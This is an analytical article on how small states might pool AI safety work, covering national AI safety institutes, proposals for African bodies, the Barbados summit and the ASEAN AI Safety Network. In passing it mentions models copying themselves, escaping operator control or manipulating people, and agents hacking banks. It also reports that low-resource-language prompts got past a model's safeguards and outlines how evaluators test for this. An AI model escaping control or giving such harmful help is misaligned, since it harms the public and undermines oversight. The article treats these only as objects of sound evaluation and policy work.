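# Regional AI safety institutions and taskforces for smaller states

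## What governments do about AI safety, and why small states struggle to do it alone

Regional AI safety institutions are bodies through which neighbouring states share the work of testing advanced AI systems, tracking the harm these systems cause and advising ministers about them. The European Union has a central office of this kind, with legal powers. Southeast Asian states have agreed on a looser network, and there are proposals for Africa and the Caribbean. The idea matters most to small states, because their banks, schools and ministries use much the same AI products as those elsewhere, but their governments employ very few people who can examine them.

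These schemes all adapt a national model. In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises government. Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as government bodies with technical staff and no regulatory power, working almost entirely on the safety of advanced AI. They focused mainly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, the American one has had three names in three years, and several governments gave similar work to an office with another title. "AI safety institute" serves as the general term for all of them.

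### What an institute does

Most government work on AI safety starts with model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators begin with a question, such as how much a model would help someone break into a company's network. They choose or write relevant tasks, choose the model's settings and run it, often many times. They also try to get more out of it with better prompts, extra software tools or more time to reason. This step, called elicitation, matters because a test without enough of it will understate what a determined user could achieve. The evaluators then score the results and search the logs for bugs that might have spoiled the run. In July 2026 the institutes' international network completed its first joint guidance on these steps. The summary in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*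 (2026) emphasizes comparability, so that evaluators can interpret one another's results.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's *About* page says it examines, among other things, whether models can help with cyberattacks, how strong their safeguards against misuse are, whether they could copy themselves or slip out of their operators' control, and how they might manipulate people. Institutes also research these risks and possible remedies themselves, and the British one has more than £15 million in grants for outside teams.

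Governments also work on standards, though their approaches vary. Araujo and colleagues found that the Japanese and American institutes worked on voluntary testing procedures, while the EU's AI Office was setting standards that feed into binding regulation. The AI Office differs from the institutes because it polices the whole European AI market as well as doing an institute's work.

Incident tracking looks like the least developed function. It means collecting reports of AI systems that failed or did harm, so that others can learn from them. A British MP asked how the institute systematically got information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. The minister's reply of March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opened with the institute's work with AI developers on measuring capabilities, which is a different activity. In the United States, a House committee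 advanced a bill in June 2026 for a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A small state may therefore not find a mature incident system to copy at any of the big institutes.

The institutes cannot give orders, so they depend on others listening to them. The British institute's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its directors can raise matters directly with the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that a minister has told the House of Lords the institute will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Such closeness to the top of government also has risks. Two former officials told the Associated Press that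 the White House recently asked officials at the American centre to report to it informally (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Some critics fear that the administration will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre prominence and money.

### How large the institutes are

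The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

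Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff there in October 2024. The House bill to put the centre into law would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs.

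If the legislature with the most AI companies on its territory cannot say within a factor of five what a competent institute costs, small states and everyone else have no agreed minimum to aim for. Older figures from other countries do not establish one either. Canada had announced C$50 million by 2024, and in 2022 Singapore put $37 million into the research centre that later became its institute.

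### What counts as a small state

The World Bank and the Commonwealth of Nations define small states as those with populations of up to 1.5 million, though both also include some larger countries with similar difficulties, such as Jamaica and Lesotho. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore founded in 1992, includes countries of up to about 10 million people. It has more than 100 members, over half of the UN. Barbados, Malta and Tonga meet the narrower definition, and the wider one adds countries such as Laos and Costa Rica. Countries in both groups have, to different degrees, a population or administration too small to staff every specialised public function.

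Small states struggle partly because the work does not shrink with the population. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks takes as many engineers, as much computing time and as many weeks for a country of 100,000 people as for one of 100 million. Britain's £66 million comes to a little under £1 for each of its roughly 69 million people. The same institute would cost £44 a head in a country of 1.5 million, and £660 a head in one of 100,000, which is about the population of Tonga.

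No small state would build an institute on the British scale. A team of ten specialists, at a full cost of £100,000 each, would cost £1 million a year. In a country of 1.5 million people, that is 67 pence a head, which a finance ministry could probably find. In Tonga it would be £10 a head, which would be much harder to fund. For the larger of the small states, finding the specialists may well be harder than paying them. A useful team needs someone who understands network intrusion, someone who understands biology, and several engineers who can run large models, and a small country may have one of each or none. Private employers and foreign institutes will compete for the same people. The team can lose its only expertise in a subject when one person leaves, and even if everyone stays, there may not be enough local work to keep their skills current.

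A government can do useful AI safety work with limited resources. The French institute, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators short of time, computing power, access and expertise. As the AI Security Institute summarises it, evaluators should first settle what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run light tests to see whether anything needs a closer look. A fisheries ministry choosing a chatbot, for example, does not need a laboratory. Population is also only a rough guide to capacity. Singapore has about 6 million people and belongs to the Forum of Small States, yet its institute leads international testing work. But Singapore is rich, has strong universities and had an existing research centre to convert, so its example is of limited use to a country like Lesotho.

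### Which tasks are the same everywhere

Pooling, where several states pay for and use one shared capacity, makes sense only for work whose results apply in more than one country. Much AI safety work meets this condition. A company generally sells the same underlying model in Bridgetown as in London, and if that model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it can do so in both places. One careful test is therefore useful to every government that trusts the tester and can see the result.

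Other work has to be done locally. The Singapore institute's contribution to the network's recent papers distinguishes testing a model from testing a system, meaning the whole product that people use, with its instructions, data and connections to other software. Two health ministries can build patient helplines on the same model and get products that fail in different ways. One helpline may work in English and the other in Tetum, a language of Timor-Leste for which developers have had little training text and even less reason to test. Work on elections, national law and emergencies is also local. If the helpline gives out wrong doses, somebody has to answer the telephone and know which hospital to ring.

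Most of an institute's jobs turn out to have a part of each kind.

| Job | Much the same everywhere | Different in each country |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Dangerous capabilities of a frontier model; whether it evades control | Safeguards in national languages; behaviour of products built for local services |
| Risk research | Test methods, software tools, general findings | How exposed the country's own infrastructure is |
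| Standards | Test procedures and reporting formats | Fit with national law and public purchasing |
| Incident tracking | A common form for reports; technical diagnosis | Receiving reports, warning the public, restoring a service |
| Advice to government | What current models can do | Elections, legislation, what ministers can afford |

The work in the left-hand column is well suited to sharing, but because it is the same everywhere, it need not be done in the region. A small state might simply read what London publishes. The case for a regional body may be stronger for the work in the right-hand column, because neighbours often resemble each other. The English-speaking islands of the eastern Caribbean share a language, a legal tradition and a currency, so a test or a model law written for one of them would need little change for the next. Southeast Asia has far more languages and several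 legal traditions, so a shared office there could take over less of the local work.

### The international network

Governments already share some of the common work worldwide. Their institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the network's stated focus is now the science of measurement.

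The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not list Kenya among those present at the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, which raised some doubt about its membership. But the AI Security Institute named Kenya as a member in February 2026 and again that July, so Kenya appears to have missed the meeting without losing its membership. It is the only African member, and with more than 50 million people it is not a small state.

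Joint testing is the clearest example of what the members do together. The third exercise, whose results Singapore and Britain published in time for Vancouver, dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Australia contributed to both, drawing on four organisations outside the department: a national research agency's data arm, a university institute, a non-profit research institute and a security firm. The exercise is a modest precedent for dividing up the work. It also shows that members need technical experts of their own, either on staff or available to call on, to take part.

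No country with fewer than 1.5 million people has its own seat in the network, and Singapore is the only member that counts as small even under the wider definition. Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Estonia all have fewer than 1.5 million people, but the European Union represents them as a regional member, with the European Commission attending on its behalf. Regional representation therefore already exists in this field, and it has not stopped France, a larger member state, from holding its own seat. The Caribbean and the Pacific islands have neither national nor regional seats.

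Outsiders can still read what the network and its members publish, which is useful to a government with no specialists, but it is less certain how far they can rely on it. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, along with sound measurement. That is legitimate, and every member presumably does the same, but a state without a seat has nobody to advocate for its interests in those discussions.

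Neighbouring states can pool their efforts in four main ways. A regional taskforce is a temporary group of experts or officials from several states, with a set task and an end date. A network with a secretariat leaves the work to its member states and adds a small permanent staff to organise it, without power over the members. A central office is a permanent regional body whose own specialists do the work for all its members. Some central offices also have legal powers. In a secondment, a government or institute lends its experts to another body for a fixed period.

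## Regional taskforces and a continental institute: proposals for Africa and the Caribbean

Researchers have published two fairly detailed plans for sharing AI safety work across Africa. One begins with a temporary group of experts and the other with a permanent institute. Both cover the whole continent, from Nigeria to the Seychelles, so some parts suit small states better than others. In the Caribbean, the latest push came in November 2026 from Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados and concerned computing power and the terms on which companies sell AI, as well as testing.

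### A temporary group that leads to a permanent one

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes a two-step plan to the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of some 40 African countries with companies and other partners, was still setting up the Council at the time. The Council would first convene a working group of experts on AI safety and security, which would advise it and help establish a permanent regional body. The paper calls the permanent body a "task force", but it would look more like a central office, and the working group would be the temporary taskforce.

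The group's members would be African AI safety experts who already work in the field, so the Council could convene them immediately. The Council would host the group but leave it free to work with other organisations. The group would agree on a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council on strategy and help governments write national policies. Its members could also represent the Council at international meetings. Wiaterek and colleagues expect large benefits at low cost, because they think Africa will miss some important information about risks unless it is represented at such meetings. They describe Africa as excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although Kenya is a member. Kenya represents only itself, however, and has no obligation to share what it learns with other African states such as the Comoros.

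The permanent body would have more to do. Its experts would check that AI models used in Africa meet safety standards, and would study how AI risks appear in particular countries, so that governments have some evidence on which to base their rules. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on existing research groups, including the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. They expect countries to eventually develop their own safety units, after which the regional body would become a forum for exchanging methods. That is plausible for Nigeria or Kenya, but the Seychelles, with roughly 120,000 people, may never have a national unit and would still need the regional experts after its larger neighbours no longer did.

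The main reason to start with a working group is speed. Wiaterek and colleagues cite recommendations that allow 12 to 24 months, or longer, for building national AI governance, and they think AI is improving too quickly for that. A group of people who already know the subject needs no treaty, no premises and hardly any recruitment. It also requires little from the Council, which the researchers expected to focus on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation.

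The proposal sets no end date, headcount or budget for the group, and names no funder. It also leaves the Council to decide who hosts the permanent body, how autonomous it is and how it recruits. These are large gaps in a plan for an institution, but they are less serious in an early proposal to a council that had barely begun.

Some of the proposal's best evidence concerns language. Wiaterek and colleagues report that language models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can bypass their safeguards more easily. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. That result alone is weak evidence about current products, but a UN scientific panel reported in November 2026 that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in a range of languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according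 to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Testing for this weakness is fairly simple. Evaluators translate a set of dangerous requests, send them to the model, and ask a fluent speaker whether the replies would help somebody do harm. This requires fluent speakers more than computing power, and a laboratory in London may have no Zulu speakers.

### A permanent institute with local teams

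Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, proposed going directly to an African AI Safety Institute. Wiaterek and Abungu are among the paper's 25 authors, so the two plans are not independent. The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, research the risks in the region and work out policies to reduce them. It would also help national regulators build their skills and raise African concerns with governments elsewhere.

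The institute would set up local task teams for particular problems. Segun and colleagues give the example of misinformation meant to manipulate public opinion. Such a team resembles a taskforce but is backed by a permanent institute. When an election is over and the team disbands, the institute can keep the data, the test questions and perhaps some of the people. The working group in the other plan would have no permanent body to pass these to until the Council created one.

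The institute would start with models from African developers, although many of the systems used across the continent come from abroad. To test frontier models, it would first have to secure advanced computing. Segun and colleagues cite estimates that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, and say the shortage makes complex automated evaluations difficult. However, the hardware evaluators need depends on the model. When they test a closed model through its developer's online service, they use the developer's machines and need money and permission. To run a model that anyone can download, they need their own or rented hardware. An African institute could therefore check the safeguards of commercial chatbots in Swahili well before it had a supercomputer.

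The institute is one part of a five-part plan, which also covers human rights and public education. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, with test sets in at least 25 African languages. An annual forum under the African Union Commission would bring together all 55 member states. It would publish a yearly report on incidents and emerging risks, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies. Segun and colleagues want the forum to have a mandate of at least ten years to preserve institutional memory. They suggest funding from companies and non-profit organisations, but do not give a budget for the institute or say which governments or organisations would found it.

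### How little safety work there was to build on

Segun and colleagues support their case by citing the first Global Index on Responsible AI, which found any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African countries it measured (11 of 41). The index's researchers examined 138 countries on 19 topics. On this topic, they looked for government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by others, such as universities and charities, and counted a country as active if they found evidence of any one of these.

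This is a low bar, since a university project could put a country among the eleven even if its government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds, and part of it was a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. The figure may therefore overstate what African governments have done. It may also miss some of their work, because researchers can overlook unpublished activity. They collected their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so the 26.8% is best read as describing 2023. South Africa's draft AI policy framework, which has a provisional section on safety, came out later, in 2024. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* announced a second edition of the index for July 2026, drawing on more than 100,000 data points.

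The Global Center, a research organisation, produces the index, employs several of the paper's authors and helps to run a new safety hub in Cape Town. It has therefore measured the gap and offered to help fill it. Such overlap is common enough in a young field with few specialists, and the count is easy to follow, but a government weighing the proposal should know about it.

The smallest countries seem to have even less to build on. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) listed 13 African countries with a national AI strategy, 14 that were preparing one and 23 for which it had no information. Of the seven African countries with fewer than 1.5 million people, Mauritius had a strategy, Djibouti was preparing one, and Cabo Verde, the Comoros and Eswatini were among the 23 without information. The list omitted São Tomé and Príncipe and the Seychelles. A country with a strategy may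 still be far from able to test a model, but a government without one may have no official responsible for reading test reports produced elsewhere.

### What African institutions have done since

Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council in Rabat in February 2025, and its board formally established the Council that November. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists the 15 members. Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Togo has the smallest population of these countries, at more than nine million, so none of the ministers represents a small state under the narrower definition. The eight independent members include executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange and the Africa director of the Gates Foundation. The foundation also provided start-up money for work on the Council's strategy (TechAfrica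 News, 2025).

Wiaterek and colleagues asked for a working group with some independence from the Council before anyone knew who the Council's members would be. Their request is more pressing now because a safety group hosted by the Council would have to assess products made by Google and Microsoft while executives of both companies sat on the Council. The executives' knowledge could be useful to the group, but they should probably have no say over which products it tests or what it publishes.

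The Council held its first meeting on 24 January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). Its members first met in person around the start of March, at a telecommunications trade fair in Barcelona. There, Smart Africa's director for AI described progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026), which gives few specifics.

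By December the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. None is specifically about safety, although the governance group could take it up. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to support the six groups. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes a series of short sprints in which policymakers and outside experts work on a single question from one of the groups. The announcement gave no dates and did not explain how the organisers would choose participants. Still, a sprint is close to a very small taskforce. If the governance group used a sprint to ask how well chatbot safeguards work in Swahili, it could get some of what Wiaterek and colleagues proposed without creating a new body.

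The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, approved in July 2024, calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI's implications for peace and security. By August 2025 the Union had appointed an advisory group on peace, security and governance, according to Segun and colleagues. The strategy also calls for independent oversight institutions in the member states, but Tombe and Kilungu found in April 2026 that these did not yet exist. Kenya had an AI taskforce, Mauritius a working group, and Egypt and Zambia national councils, but all were government bodies with limited powers of oversight.

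Tombe and Kilungu want oversight to be independent because governments can cause the harm themselves. They give the example of a former Ethiopian state minister who posted a widely shared AI-generated video urging Ethiopia to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab. A taskforce of officials from neighbouring states would find such a case very awkward to investigate. Its members could agree to test foreign chatbots but ignore one another's propaganda, which would leave the region with no shared check on one of its more serious risks.

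A smaller group of neighbouring states may find it easier to agree. In November 2026, ministers of the East African Community were considering a draft regional AI strategy, as Whitehead reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will make anyone responsible for testing.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, has made a more concrete start. The university and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it in November 2025 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The hub is a university centre with no member states, and ministers do not have to give it information or respond to its advice. This limits its influence, but it can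 study what governments do without their consent.

Much of the hub's current work concerns the harm AI does to women and girls. Its researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to classify the harms and keep registers of them. Even the large national institutes have done little to develop this kind of incident tracking. The hub also trains researchers and works on policy. It is the closest existing body to the institute that Segun and colleagues proposed, and its leaders, Rachel Adams and Jonathan Shock, co-wrote the paper with Segun.

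### What small states asked for in Barbados

Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and help for countries that need it. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in poorer countries.

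A regional pool of chips would address one of the shortages that Segun and colleagues describe. Evaluators on several islands could share the chips to run downloadable models, and the pool would be in use for more of the year than any one country's hardware. But it would not supply the evaluators. If governments pay for chips before they have anyone to run tests, other users will presumably take up the time, and replacing the chips will be hard to justify on safety grounds.

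Mottley said at the summit that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said "it has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could decline to sell on those terms, but refusing would be harder if a dozen governments asked for the same clause. Segun and colleagues also list joint negotiation among their annual forum's jobs.

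A regional taskforce would be well suited to drafting such a clause. A few lawyers, purchasing officials and engineers could write it in a few months, and it would remain useful after the taskforce disbanded. They would have to decide who may order a shutdown, how quickly the company must comply, and what happens to a hospital that depends on the service. Each government would still need its own emergency plan, because everything built on a model stops working when the model is switched off.

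### Whether to start with something temporary

Evaluators learn to test AI models largely by doing it, and a working group that meets quarterly for a year has only four meetings. Its members may spend the first agreeing on what to examine and the last on their report. They could disband with a good understanding of AI policy but very little practice at testing a model. Any trust they had built with AI companies would probably lapse, and their results would soon be out of date as companies released new models.

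Small states have more difficulty keeping expertise after a working group ends. A Kenyan expert can return to a university department or research institute with colleagues in the same field, while an official from the Comoros may return to a ministry where nobody else does this work and have little chance to practise. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, warned a February 2026 roundtable about AI systems that make Africa dependent instead of building its capacity. A safety programme can also create dependence if the experts take their knowledge with them when they leave.

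Wiaterek and colleagues can reasonably answer that they never asked the working group to test anything. The group would agree a position, advise the Council and help to establish the permanent body, whose staff would do the technical work. Agreeing a position is useful in itself. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Their governments could benefit from a group that advises them on what to ask for, even if it never tests a model.

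Britain's AI Safety Institute is also a good precedent for making a temporary body permanent. The government set it up as a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the institute within months. But that taskforce had £100 million and answered to one government, which could make it permanent without anyone else's agreement. A regional group would need agreement from several governments, each with its own budget and its own preference for where the office should be.

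The record so far does not support the hope that a regional taskforce can be set up quickly. Almost a year passed between the announcement of the Africa AI Council and its first meeting, about as long as the shortest national timetable that Wiaterek and colleagues considered too slow. They published their plan in May 2025, and 19 months later the Council had no working group devoted to safety. This is only one case, and the delay came partly from an open call that drew more than 400 applications. Choosing ten known experts would take less time, but someone would still have to decide to convene them, and the Council, which has six other priorities, has not done so.

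Cost is a weaker reason to start small than it appears. If twelve experts each gave one day a week for a year, at a full-time rate of £100,000, their time would cost £240,000, or £16,000 for each of fifteen states, before travel. A permanent team of ten at £1 million a year would cost each state about £67,000, which is less than one specialist's pay. Equal shares would be unfair to the poorest members, and an office has other expenses, but the difference is small beside most government budgets. Ministers who hesitate over a permanent body may worry less about money than about where it will be based, who will control it and whether its work will be good. A temporary group can help with the last concern by producing work for them to judge.

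To give its members a testing capacity, a taskforce would have to do at least one real test. It could realistically check a few widely used chatbots in two or three shared languages within a year, especially if a university provided the engineers and looked after the results. The Cape Town hub could do this for southern Africa. Officials from small states would learn more by working on the test for several months than by attending meetings about it. The group could publish its questions and methods, except any that would help an attacker, so that others can repeat the test on the next model. It would also help if the members agreed before starting on who will take over the work, as African governments eventually had to do for disease control and medicines. If they cannot agree, they can still use a taskforce to draft a contract clause or a common position, but they should not count on it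 to give them a testing capacity.

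## A voluntary network with a secretariat: the ASEAN AI Safety Network

On paper, Southeast Asia is further than Africa towards a regional body for AI safety. On 26 October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe). The network is to have a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. ASEAN's eleven members differ greatly in size and wealth. Brunei and Timor-Leste each have fewer than 1.5 million people, Laos and Singapore count as small under the wider definition, and Indonesia has more than 280 million people.

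### The case for a network that binds nobody

Malaysia proposed the network while it chaired ASEAN, and its officials have made much of the public case for it. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from an agency of the Malaysian digital ministry, stresses that members are at different stages with AI and that all should be able to take part. A government with no specialists can send an official to a course, and one with a testing institute can lead an exercise. Requiring each member to have a national team of evaluators would exclude the countries that most need help.

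A voluntary network also avoids an argument about whose rules to follow. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, is the region's first comprehensive one, as Kashyap explains in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (2026). Like the European Union's, it places stricter requirements, such as testing and human oversight, on riskier systems. Other members have moved more slowly. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any member could block a regional body with the power to impose Vietnam's approach or to weaken it. A network can help Vietnam work out which test results to demand from suppliers and help Brunei choose a chatbot for a ministry, without either government giving anything up. Brookings' *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (2025) describes this mix of local rules and regional coordination as typical of Southeast Asia and as something other regions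 might learn from.

Doing without a treaty should also save time. ASEAN governments began negotiating their legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement in 2023. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, and it should enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). By contrast, digital ministers endorsed the network as a project in January 2025, and heads of government issued a declaration on it nine months later.

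Supporters could add that governments may be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. For example, a health ministry whose helpline gave out wrong doses has little reason to tell a regional regulator, but more reason to warn colleagues who might be about to buy the same product.

### What the leaders agreed

ASEAN already had substantial guidance on AI. In 2024 it adopted a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn calls a baseline standard for the region. In 2025 it added an expanded guide on generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap running to 2030, according to Kao's *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). The roadmap's actions include training workers, improving the public sector's ability to deal with AI, and encouraging developers to design and test systems inclusively (ASEAN, 2025). Governments can learn a lot about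 good practice from these documents, but they still need someone to check whether products meet it.

ASEAN's (2025) declaration opens with the members' shared interest in AI's potential and in reducing its risks. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's four main functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines, and supporting national and regional safeguards. The leaders also acknowledged the problems of misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm, and uneven technical capacity among the members.

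Participation is voluntary and the declaration is non-binding, so no member has to test a model, publish a result or warn its neighbours about an incident. The declaration does encourage members to align with regional principles and international standards. That encouragement, combined with training, may help a government that wants to align but lacks the staff, though it won't change what a government does if it would rather not know about problems with AI systems.

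The network also ranks below an existing body, ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance. The group grew out of a recommendation in the 2024 guide, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from IMDA, the Singaporean regulator that led the guide's drafting. It writes regional frameworks and standards and develops assessments for particular industries. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the digital ministers put AI safety "under the lead of" the working group and called the network one of its "supporting mechanisms". Their examples of joint work were sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision. Most of this work concerns adopting AI, and only the sandboxes come close to testing it.

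The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), which the ministers agreed with Japan the day before, covers testing more clearly. It promises more collaboration with the working group on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. It mentions the network separately, in connection with a partnership programme "which focuses on capacity building". If that division holds, the network will mostly train people and the working group will oversee the tests. That could work, but officials who learn evaluation in the partnership programme will need access to the testing programme to practise it.

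### Partners and money

The leaders gave outsiders a large role in the network. CADE's account lists ASEAN's dialogue partners (countries with which it has formal relations, such as Japan and China), universities, industry and civil society. Civil society groups are included as contributors to policy, which is more than many intergovernmental bodies offer them. Their presence could matter because they may be more willing than the network's officials to point out harm that a government has caused.

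Japan has been a particularly active partner. Its 2026 work plan covers language models and staff development in each member state (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan*, 2026). In November 2026, Japan added an AI safety and security partnership with ASEAN (EconoTimes, *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit*, 2026). China is also interested, and Kao told an audience in Shanghai that ASEAN and China could coordinate more closely on standards, training and safety norms.

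Partners have their own preferences for AI governance. Japan wants to align ASEAN's generative AI guide with the G7 Hiroshima Process's code of conduct for AI developers, and China promotes its own governance initiative. A secretariat with a secure budget could take what it found useful from each, but one that depended on partners for its programmes would find it harder to refuse courses or tests that suited the donor better than a member state such as Laos.

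The leaders did not decide where the budget would come from. They told the digital ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model" and an operational framework, and asked Malaysia to bring a formal proposal to the ministers' meeting in January 2026. The Hanoi declaration from that meeting gives no budget figure or staff numbers for the network, but it encourages partners and international organisations to help finance ASEAN's digital work in general.

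One possible source of money within the region is the ASEAN Digital Fund. At the same meeting, the ministers agreed to create it from an older ASEAN IT fund and make it better suited to the work of their senior officials, according to the Vietnamese outlet VJST. The network is meant to support those officials, so it is an obvious candidate for a grant, though it is unclear whether it will get one. ASEAN is used to funding digital cooperation project by project. In ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), the ministers counted 82 approved projects under their previous five-year plan. Project money works well for a workshop or a translation but is less suitable for keeping permanent evaluators.

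### Who would run it

The secretariat would run the network's operations, and a Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials would set its direction. The final arrangements may differ from this description, which comes from the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), a briefing by an association of American companies written in anticipation of Malaysia's proposal.

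Under such a structure, many of the same officials might both direct the network and receive its advice. The advantage is that someone who reads a report could act on it. But each official on the council would answer to a government, so a case like the Ethiopian video would be as awkward for the network as for an African taskforce. Publication rules agreed in advance would help, especially if they covered products that governments had bought or built.

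Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament on 24 November 2026 that Malaysia, the host country, was also developing a national body, the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, to research, test and assess AI risks (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). A bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents, which the government would use to spot patterns of risk. Gobind mentioned chatbots and AI companions that children become emotionally dependent on.

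Malaysia's institute could make the network much more useful. The secretariat could consult evaluators in the same country, and other members could adopt Malaysia's incident form. A shared form would need few resources, and it would let Brunei recognise a fraud that Malaysians had already reported. But the institute could also take the people and money the secretariat needs. Malaysia has fewer specialists than the countries with the largest institutes, and if it has to choose, its parliament will presumably want the national institute staffed first.

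### A launch that keeps moving

In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) put the network's first rollout in early 2026. Two days after the leaders adopted the declaration, Gobind said the headquarters would open in Kuala Lumpur early the next year (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). In December, after the ministers had approved Malaysia's proposal, the US-ASEAN Business Council still expected that timing.

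The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Afterwards Gobind announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that Kuala Lumpur would host the secretariat (The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026)). Their endorsement was a smaller step than approving a budget, since the heads of government had already adopted the declaration in October.

Six months later, the network had still not been formally established. Kao said in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 that it "will be formally established within this year". He also said that its establishment "aligns with global calls" for an international network, repeating word for word a sentence The Sun had quoted from him eleven months earlier.

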